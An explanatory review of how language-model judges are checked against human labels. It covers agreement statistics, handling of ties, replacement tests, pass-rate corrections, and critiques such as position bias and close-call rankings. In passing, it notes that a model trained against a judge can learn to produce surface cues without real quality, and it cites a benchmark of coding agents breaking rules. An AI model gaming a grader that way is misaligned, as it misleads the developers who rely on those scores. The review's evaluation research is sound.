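# Language models as judges of generated text: agreement with human labels and the case for judging in stages

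## Language models as graders, and how their grading is checked

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares text, most often text that other language models have written. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to count how often a model breaks a safety rule, and to supply preference signals in training. Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them, usually by counting how often a judge gives the same answer as a person. Researchers disagree about what that count shows and about whether a judge does better when it splits one verdict into several smaller ones.

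Older automatic tools score a text by the words and short phrases it shares with a reference text. Researchers use one such tool, BLEU, mainly for translation and another, ROUGE, for summaries. This method works tolerably when good answers resemble one another, but it can score a false sentence above a roughly correct one. If the reference is "The bank raised its rates in March", the false sentence "The bank cut its rates in March" shares six of its seven words, while the roughly correct "Borrowing became more expensive that spring" shares none. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, attribute the poor results of such measures on stories and instructional texts to this reliance on surface overlap. For a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", there is usually no reference to compare with.

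People can grade such text, but they are slow and expensive. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that having one person label 80 comparisons costs $30, compared with $2 for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Summaries written to specific instructions are even harder to grade. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) found that one annotation task took about 30 minutes, and that only around 5% of the crowdworkers who took the qualification tests did well enough to be hired.

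### Three formats, with or without reasoning

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the approach and described two basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer to a question, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers, or declares a tie if the prompt allows one. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (6 systems make 15 pairs, and 20 make 190). Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but its scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

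In a third format, the judge sees both answers side by side and scores each, and the answer with the higher score wins. *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes judging in stages, uses this format because it keeps a comparison's sensitivity to small differences and still produces numerical scores.

Any of these prompts can also include a request for written reasoning, or "chain-of-thought". A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score cannot have influenced it. When Wang and colleagues moved the explanation in front of the score, GPT-4's agreement with their labels rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, and that of ChatGPT, a weaker OpenAI model, rose from 44.4% to 52.6%. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve a maths problem before grading answers to it, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 20 trials, down from 14. Showing GPT-4 its own separately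 written solution as a reference cut that to 3.

Reasoning does not always help, though. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better. Asking for reasoning first lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. When it reasoned first, GPT-4 often favoured the polished answer even more.

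### Known biases

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 was more consistent, but it still gave conflicting results on 46.3% of these pairs when the order changed. The conflict rate fell to 5% when GPT-4 compared Vicuna with a clearly weaker model, so order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

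The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice with the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Wang and colleagues instead average the scores from the two orders. GPT-4 agreed with their labels 60.9% of the time with six samples in a single order, and 62.5% with three samples in each order. This small gain comes from balancing the order, since the total number of samples was the same.

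Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Own-family preference is a tendency to favour text from the judge's own model or a related one. In early data from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish whether models have this bias.

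Newer models do better, but unevenly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that went to the first answer. This bias was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts every time it ran, so repeatable verdicts can still be biased. Answer length had almost no correlation with any judge's verdicts, although a correlation across a whole test set is a weaker test of length bias than deliberately padding answers.

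Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that models which reason at length before answering show almost no position effects. But their tasks were multiple-choice and document questions with one right answer, while judges often have to compare texts of nearly equal quality.

### The answer keys

Meta-evaluation tests the judge itself, normally by comparing its judgments with human labels, which are people's recorded scores or preferences. Five test sets recur in this literature.

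**FairEval**, from Wang and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B. Three of the paper's authors independently marked each pair as a win, tie or loss, and the majority view became the label.

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions with answers from six models. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. They could vote for a tie.

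**LLMBar**, by Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. They checked every pair by hand and allowed no ties. For each of the 319 pairs in the adversarial set, they picked a worse answer that had surface appeal. Two experts who labelled a sample of 80 pairs agreed on 94% of them.

**InstruSum**, by Liu and colleagues, pairs 100 news articles with specific requests, such as a timeline of one person's experiences. Three crowdworkers ranked five summaries for each article and request, with ties allowed.

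Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built **RewardBench** to test reward models, which score text during training. It holds 2,985 pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, without ties. Of these, 984 pair correct code with buggy code, and others come from LLMBar and MT-Bench, so many of the labels are not new human votes.

### Agreement, kappa, balanced accuracy and rank correlation

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the key. It is easy to read, but guessing alone can produce a good deal of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

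$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge's labels and the key's labels each kept their own proportions but were assigned at random. Suppose the key marks answer A as better in half of 100 pairs and answer B in the other half, and the judge also splits its choices evenly. Then $p_e$ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they agree on 80 pairs, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with similar figures, 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

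Suppose the judge must pass or fail each text, and 5% of the texts deserve to fail. A judge that passes everything misses every failure but still agrees with the key 95% of the time. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is also 0.95 (1 × 0.95 for passes plus 0 × 0.05 for failures), so kappa is 0.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when a label is rare. If the key fails 2 texts in 100 and the judge fails 2 different ones, they agree on 96% of the texts, but kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports that one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and slightly negative values for two others. It attributes such low scores largely to the rarity of the violations. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentages beside the chance-corrected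 figures.

Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on texts that should fail and its accuracy on texts that should pass, so the two labels count equally even when one is rare. A judge that passes everything scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which is chance level. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a rule. The table adds a judge that passes everything, and kappa values calculated from the paper's counts.

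| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | False alarms (of 917) | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 84.7% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 47 | 69 | 89.5% | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 91.7% | 0 | 0.50 |

The useless judge scores highest on plain agreement. It scores lowest on kappa, but B still scores above A, and A comes out ahead only on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different models break the rule. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by a factor, which is the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. That factor is 0.61 for A, so a true gap of 10 percentage points shows up as about 6, and it is 0.49 for B. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, but this holds only to the extent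 that the human labels are correct. They consider plain accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons, where neither position should win more often.

When the output is a ranking, researchers use a rank correlation. One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of items that the judge and people order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five systems make ten pairs, so if the judge and people agree on nine, the correlation is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

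A language model can rank systems well but judge individual texts poorly, because its errors on single texts can cancel out in an average. On InstruSum, GPT-4 ranked the five summarising systems in the same order as people did, a correlation of 1.0. When it ranked the individual summaries of each article using the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.361.

### How ties are counted

A tie can come from the person, from the judge, or from an order-swapping rule that counts inconsistent verdicts as ties. Researchers either keep ties as a third label or drop them, and the choice can greatly change measured agreement. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included, where random answers would agree on 33%. Dropping ties leaves 859 votes and raises agreement to 85% and chance agreement to 50%. Agreement between two people rises from 63% to 81%.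 With those chance levels as $p_e$, GPT-4's kappa is about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without.

Dropping ties removes the pairs that looked closest, which tends to raise a judge's measured agreement, though not always. In the DnA-Eval paper by Li and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement when it scored FairEval answers directly fell from 46.3% with ties to 42.4% without them. Keeping ties penalises a judge that cannot return one. If people call a tie on 20% of pairs, such a judge can agree with them on at most 80%.

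Agreement figures are easy to confuse because some include ties and others don't. Zeng and colleagues compare MT-Bench's 63% agreement between people with a random baseline of 50%, but that 63% includes ties, so its baseline is 33%. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of MT-Bench labels with a kappa of only 0.511, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But their percentage leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. On an even two-way choice, 84.9% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70, so ties probably account for roughly half of the gap.

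The chance baseline also depends on the number of options. In most of the tests in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the grader must pick the one correct answer from four, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench. Models score about 20 points lower on the new set, and some of that drop would occur even if the questions were no harder. A separate subset covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The grader must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it loses marks if the spread among the right answers is wider than the gap between right and wrong.

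## The case for judging a grader by its agreement with people

Researchers who test judges against human labels usually want the judge to do work that people would otherwise do. Where there is no correct answer to check against, they use human raters' opinions as the standard. On this view, a judge, like a newly hired rater, should give the labels that a competent person would give, about as reliably as that person would.

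Because people disagree with one another, a judge's agreement with people is usually compared with how often two people agree on the same items. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, calls this human–human rate a ceiling and says that a judge that reaches it "is performing at human level".

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the first turn of MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, whether or not ties were counted. On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 82% between people. When ties were included, the figures were 66% and 67%, so GPT-4 did about as well as a person but not reliably better.

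A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other if it sides with the majority more consistently than individuals do. Suppose each person independently picks the majority answer 90% of the time. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a judge that always picks the majority answer agrees with each of them 90% of the time. The rate of agreement between people is therefore a benchmark for a judge, not an upper limit.

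Some of the remaining disagreement may come from human error. When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's judgment. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These figures are weaker evidence of human error than they seem, since a fluent explanation from another person might have swayed labellers just as often.

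Agreement also rose with the gap between the models being compared, from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. A test set full of lopsided pairs will therefore overstate how well a judge agrees with people when the models are close.

Researchers still justify judges in this way. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 between its judges and the combined labels of five experts, and notes that these are within the range for pairs of experts. That comparison favours the judges, because a label combined from five people is less noisy than one person's label. The conclusion probably still holds here, because kappa was 0.66 to 0.88 between the judges and individual experts, and 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

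In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a fairer comparison changes the result. The paper compares how well a judge matches the pooled label with how well one rater matches the median of the other raters. When judging summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo fell significantly short of this human baseline on every criterion.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. The test gives a yes-or-no result and needs at least three human raters.

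1. Leave out one person, say A, and keep the labels from B and C.
2. On each item, measure how well the model's label fits the labels from B and C, and do the same for A's label. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the distance from their ratings.
3. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the model. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
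4. Subtract an allowance from A's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly larger than A's reduced share. If so, the model beats A.
6. Repeat this for B and C, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

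Suppose, out of 100 items, the model does at least as well as A on 80, and A does at least as well as the model on 75. The model leads by 5 percentage points, but the standard error is 6.7 points, so the lead could easily be luck. An allowance of 0.1 raises the lead to 15 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which is significant before the correction for several tests. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts, the model would get the same result if it trailed A by 5 points. A pass therefore means that the model is not much worse than a person, and how much worse it can be depends on the allowance.

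Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. They left Llama and Mistral out of two datasets because those models could not process images. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
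| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled annotators | 5 of 6 |
| Relation between two associated words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support that models give queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled annotators | 2 of 4 |
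| Descriptions of abstract images | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench comparisons | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

In total, there were 25 passes out of 56. Two models passed the threshold on SummEval when four labelled examples were added to the prompt, so MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompt.

This result is compatible with the 2023 one, because failing the test does not show that a model is worse than a person. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the MT-Bench items, and pairs of people agreed on 66%. But the test requires statistical evidence, and this dataset provides little. It has 120 items with about two labels each, so a left-out person was usually compared with only one other person. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model is unlikely to pass when the remaining raters are inconsistent.

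Results also varied within a dataset. On skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On SummEval, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A model can therefore pass on an overall score even though it should not replace human annotators on one of the criteria.

To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average the model's share from step 3 over all the people. They prove that the best possible judge on this measure always gives the majority label, or the mean rating when the labels are numbers. The measure usually ranks models much as accuracy or correlation does, but it ranked them very differently on SummEval. Mistral came first with 0.62, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, while GPT-4o scored 0.48 with a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues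 partly attribute this to imbalanced labels. A judge that keeps giving the most common score will often do at least as well as a person who sometimes departs from it.

### How many items need several human labels?

Because the Alternative Annotator Test treats each person separately, it requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. Crowdsourced data often lack both. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) pools the labels instead. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, like kappa, that can handle more than two raters.

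A model passes if a test at the 5% significance level rules out that replacing a person on the panel with the model increases disagreement by 10% or more. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement (1 − alpha) is 0.40, and a 10% increase would add 0.04. The test must therefore rule out an alpha of 0.56 or lower with the model on the panel.

About 100 items with three labels each are often enough to test a grader against people. Omar and colleagues simulated raters on items with known right answers. Among models that were more accurate than the simulated people, 88% passed with 100 items and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed. On real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110.

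One real dataset had an independent answer key, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing was related to accuracy. It contains photographs of everyday objects and animals, which people labelled correctly 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement can stand in for accuracy when most people are right, but weaker evidence for tasks on which people are often wrong.

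Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including some from 2026, models passed in 71 of 201 cases when they reasoned before answering. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each case raised the total to 95, though this gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, and no model passed on the other four. One of those four was about loneliness. People found the question clear and agreed almost perfectly (an alpha of 0.90), but swapping in even the best model's labels lowered alpha to 0.61.

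Passing the test means little when people barely agree. The test's allowance grows with human disagreement, so a model that answers at random can pass once alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that level, and comparing such outputs is one of developers' main uses of model judges.

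### Correlation and kappa across 54 judges

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a task on which people agree much more, deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer. Three experts and 54 language models each scored the same 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

Han and colleagues first kept the 36 judges whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. They consider this test insufficient because correlation ignores a constant error. A judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low can still correlate perfectly with people's scores, even though it underrates every system. In one hypothetical example, a harsh judge has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

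They then placed each judge in a group with the three experts and compared its average kappa with theirs. They called 23 judges "human-like" because their kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average, and 4 "super-consistent" because theirs was more than one standard deviation above it. These 27 judges form the top tier. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, at 0.813. Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than individual people or whether they miss subtleties that give people good reason to disagree.

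The argument against correlation is right in principle, but these results barely illustrate it. The 27 judges in the top tier are also the 27 with the highest correlations, so a correlation cut-off of 0.825 would have selected the same group. No judge with a high correlation was harsh or lenient enough to miss the top tier.

The size of the top tier also depends on the cut-off. It shrinks to 18 judges at half a standard deviation and grows to 33 at 1.96. Sorting near the boundary is close to arbitrary. Qwen2.5-32B made the top tier with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B missed it with 0.754, because the human average changes depending on which model is in the group.

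### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Even a judge that passes such tests makes mistakes, which distort any pass rate calculated from its verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels on a small sample to estimate how often the judge wrongly passes or fails an output, then corrects the pass rate. Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests.

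It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

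With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a reported pass rate of 0.62, the true rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60. The two rates are close here because the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel out. With the same judge, the reported rate would be 34% for a weak model with a true rate of 20%, and 83% for a strong model with a true rate of 90%.

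The correction adds uncertainty because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge labels so many that its own sampling error is negligible. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected 60% a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Labelling 200 random answers by hand gives the same margin without a judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the margin falls to about 3.4 points, which would take nearly 800 human labels without a judge. The method therefore saves human work only if the judge is accurate.

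Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average of the human labels on a random sample and uses the judge's verdicts to reduce the noise in that average. The size of the reduction depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For the judge in the example, the squared correlation is about 0.5, so in theory 200 human labels could give as precise an estimate as 400 would without the judge.

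*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends against using a judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2, because the gain is then at most a quarter. It also advises mixing human and judge labels only when people agree substantially with each other. Lee and colleagues accept the larger margin of error because their estimate stays correct even when the labelled sample and the test set contain different proportions of good answers. They show that other methods, including prediction-powered inference, can become biased in that case.

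All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against estimating them once and reusing them for every model by default, even though this takes less work, because a judge may err more often on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 60%, but the second model's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.7 instead of 0.8. The judge passes 66% of the second model's answers, and a correction based on the first model's error rates leaves the estimate at about 66%, so two equally good models appear to be 6 points apart.

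The correction also depends on the human labels being right. Lee and colleagues assume that raters either agree or settle disagreements by a set procedure, and treat the resulting label as the truth.

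## The case that agreement with people says too little

A judge can match human labels as often as another person would and still be a poor grader. It may pick the right answers for the wrong reasons, or make its mistakes on the few cases that matter most to a developer. The labels may also be a poor standard. Some of these objections apply to human labels, and others only to summarizing a judge's performance in one number.

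### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose each pair of answers in a test set contains one deciding fault, such as a wrong dose in medical advice. A judge notices the fault in a share $q$ of the pairs and picks correctly there. In the other pairs it guesses, and half of its guesses are right. Its agreement with a correct answer key is then

$$\text{agreement} = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

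A judge with 80% agreement therefore notices the fault in only 60% of the pairs, and one with 70% agreement notices it in 40%.

Kappa corrects for this kind of guessing, and on an even two-way choice it equals $q$. But it does not correct for guesses that are better than a coin toss. Suppose the judge picks the more polished answer whenever it misses the fault, and the polished answer is the better one in 70% of those pairs. Agreement is then $q + 0.7(1-q)$, so a judge with 80% agreement notices the fault in only a third of the pairs. If the more polished answer is the better one 80% of the time, a judge can reach 80% agreement without noticing any faults.

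*Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 64 open-weight judges, found that surface features strongly predict the human labels in some test sets. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations clearly beat the judges' own verdicts on adversarial pairs, but its advantage largely disappeared on tasks without strong surface cues. Surface features therefore seem to sway verdicts even when the judges' activations contain the information for better ones.

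Researchers can also compare a judge's reasons with people's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) calls the degree of match "rationale consistency". Accuracy on verdicts did not cleanly separate GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the other models in the study, but rationale consistency still showed large differences. Training judges on verdicts alone lowered their rationale consistency, while also rewarding matching reasons raised it from 25% to 37%. A reason that doesn't match may still be good, because the judge may have found a real fault that the annotators did not mention.

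Another way to test a judge is to change a text deliberately and check whether the judge detects the change. *CompareDR* (2026) tested an evaluator of long research reports both this way and against people's preferences. The evaluator agreed with people on 86.25% of 80 ordinary pairs. On 119 deliberate revisions that people had checked, it scored 64.2% on macro-F1, a measure that gives each kind of outcome equal weight. The two figures are on different scales, so the gap between them does not show how many of the agreements were due to chance. But only the revisions test whether the evaluator recognises a particular change in quality.

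Using several judges doesn't protect against error if they all rely on the same cues. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges can agree because they share a preference for surface features, and that a shared rubric can inflate their agreement further. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic grader. On 84 items that one decision model got confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, about twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human label, so some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the labels.

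When a judge agrees with people for the wrong reason, how much that matters depends on how developers use the judge. If future texts resemble the test set, a judge that follows a reliable cue will keep agreeing with people. If developers train a model against that judge, the model can learn to produce the cue without the quality it usually signals. Researchers can expose this weakness by testing the judge on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. On the adversarial pairs that Zeng and colleagues built, a judge that always chose the more polished answer would do worse than chance. The argument therefore counts against easy test sets more than against human labels. Researchers can also plant a known error in a text so that they know exactly what the judge should notice.

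### Close calls

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people much more often when the models differed widely in quality. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found a similar pattern in rankings of whole systems. They compared eight automatic rankings with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. They calculated Kendall's tau over all pairs of systems, then only over pairs whose automatic scores were close.

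| Automatic ranking | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.869 means that the automatic and human rankings put about 93% of pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.196 means about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. According to Xu and colleagues, two points is also the typical improvement that recent papers report on AlpacaEval, and over 90% of recent work on preference optimisation, a family of training methods, reports results from AlpacaEval alone. Researchers thus cite a correlation from easy comparisons to support conclusions about hard ones.

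Some of this fall is unavoidable, because when two systems are nearly equal, their order in the human ranking is also uncertain, and even a perfect judge would not always reproduce it. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found that experts also agree less with one another when the systems are close in quality. A low correlation on close pairs does mean that a two-point gain on AlpacaEval is weak evidence that people would prefer the new system, but people might not do much better than the judge with the same number of comparisons.

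The scoring method also contributes. AlpacaEval scores a system by how often the judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model. If the reference is far better than two systems, both lose almost every comparison, and their scores don't show which of the two is better. Xu and colleagues applied the same method to human votes from Chatbot Arena, using ten different reference models in turn. The resulting rankings correlated at only 0.40 to 0.58 with the site's official ranking, so even human votes produce a poor ranking when every comparison involves the same reference.

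Using more references can help. WildBench, another automatic ranking, averages results against three reference models, though this takes three times as many comparisons. For systems within two points of each other, its tau was 0.455, while none of the three references alone did better than 0. When Xu and colleagues mixed references in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons, they found no consistent gain.

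### Single texts and new systems

A judge can rank systems correctly and still misjudge many of the individual texts, as GPT-4 did on InstruSum. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a more extreme example from *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), which tested an automatic measure of chatbot replies built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The measure's system rankings matched the human rankings perfectly, but its agreement with individual human labels was as low as 0.12.

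The 0.12 appears to be a correlation between automatic scores and people's ratings of how understandable a reply is, not a 12% share of matching labels. The perfect match was between rankings on overall quality, for which the correlation on individual replies was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.47 on the other. Each ranking also covered only about five sources of replies, one of them human, so a perfect match was not hard to achieve. The warning is sound, but 0.42 and 0.47 illustrate it more fairly than 0.12.

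Agreement can also fall when developers build the judge into the systems it grades. Dietz and colleagues tested this with UMBRELA, a language-model judge that rates how relevant a passage is to a search query. UMBRELA and human assessors gave similar rankings of the 60 best systems in a 2024 search competition, with a tau of 0.84, and disagreed about the order of 8% of the pairs. Dietz and colleagues then used UMBRELA's ratings to reorder each system's search results and compared the two rankings of systems again.

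Human assessors also rated the reordered results higher, so the systems had improved. But UMBRELA and the assessors now disagreed on 18% of the pairs. Tau fell to 0.63, and among the top 20 systems it was only 0.44. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, UMBRELA scored twelve systems above 0.95, while their scores from human labels were between 0.68 and 0.72. The experiment is an extreme case, since the same ratings ordered the results and graded them. Still, it shows that a good match on one group of systems may not carry over to systems that developers have tuned to the judge. Only fresh human labels revealed the problem, which is a reason to keep comparing judges with people.

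### Rare failures

A judge that looks for rare failures can be right almost every time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses contain a serious failure. A judge catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is about 100 responses. It agrees with a correct key 99% of the time, but only 10 of its 110 flags, or 9%, are real. In general, the share of flags that are real, called precision, is

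$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)f}$$

where $b$ is the share of responses that contain a failure (the base rate), $s$ is the share of failures that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of good responses that it flags. When $b$ is tiny, $f$ must be tiny too. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision in this example from 9% to 50%. Balanced accuracy, at 99.5%, hides the problem here, while kappa, at about 0.17, reveals it.

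*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. Its judges check responses for failures such as false claims, discriminatory framing or excessive praise, and analysts review what they flag. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use, it confirmed only 6% of them. On one day, an update to the underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%, although the responses had not become less accurate.

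The team tested 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, on 2,482 synthetic cases. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which the team confirmed 24, or 0.6%. Afterwards they raised 88, and the team confirmed 43, or 49%. The team had made three kinds of change:

- **Repeated runs.** Most judges now run up to three, four or five times on the same response, and raise a flag only if every run fails it.
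- **A different model for each task.** GPT-5.4 took over most of the structural and mathematical checks, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most judgements of tone and writing.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the judge, the new wording reserves a fail for unambiguous faults, requires the fault to dominate the response, or tells the judge to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it on any one item of a checklist.

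The first and third changes can help reduce false alarms. If one run wrongly flags 8% of cases and the runs err independently, three runs will all wrongly flag the same case only 0.05% of the time. Runs of one model on the same text tend to repeat their errors, so the real gain is smaller. Requiring three fails can also miss more real failures. A judge that catches 95% of them in one run would catch 86% in three independent runs. Checklists increase false alarms when any item can trigger a fail. If ten items each raise a false alarm on 1% of good responses and their errors are independent, the checklist will wrongly fail almost 10% of good responses.

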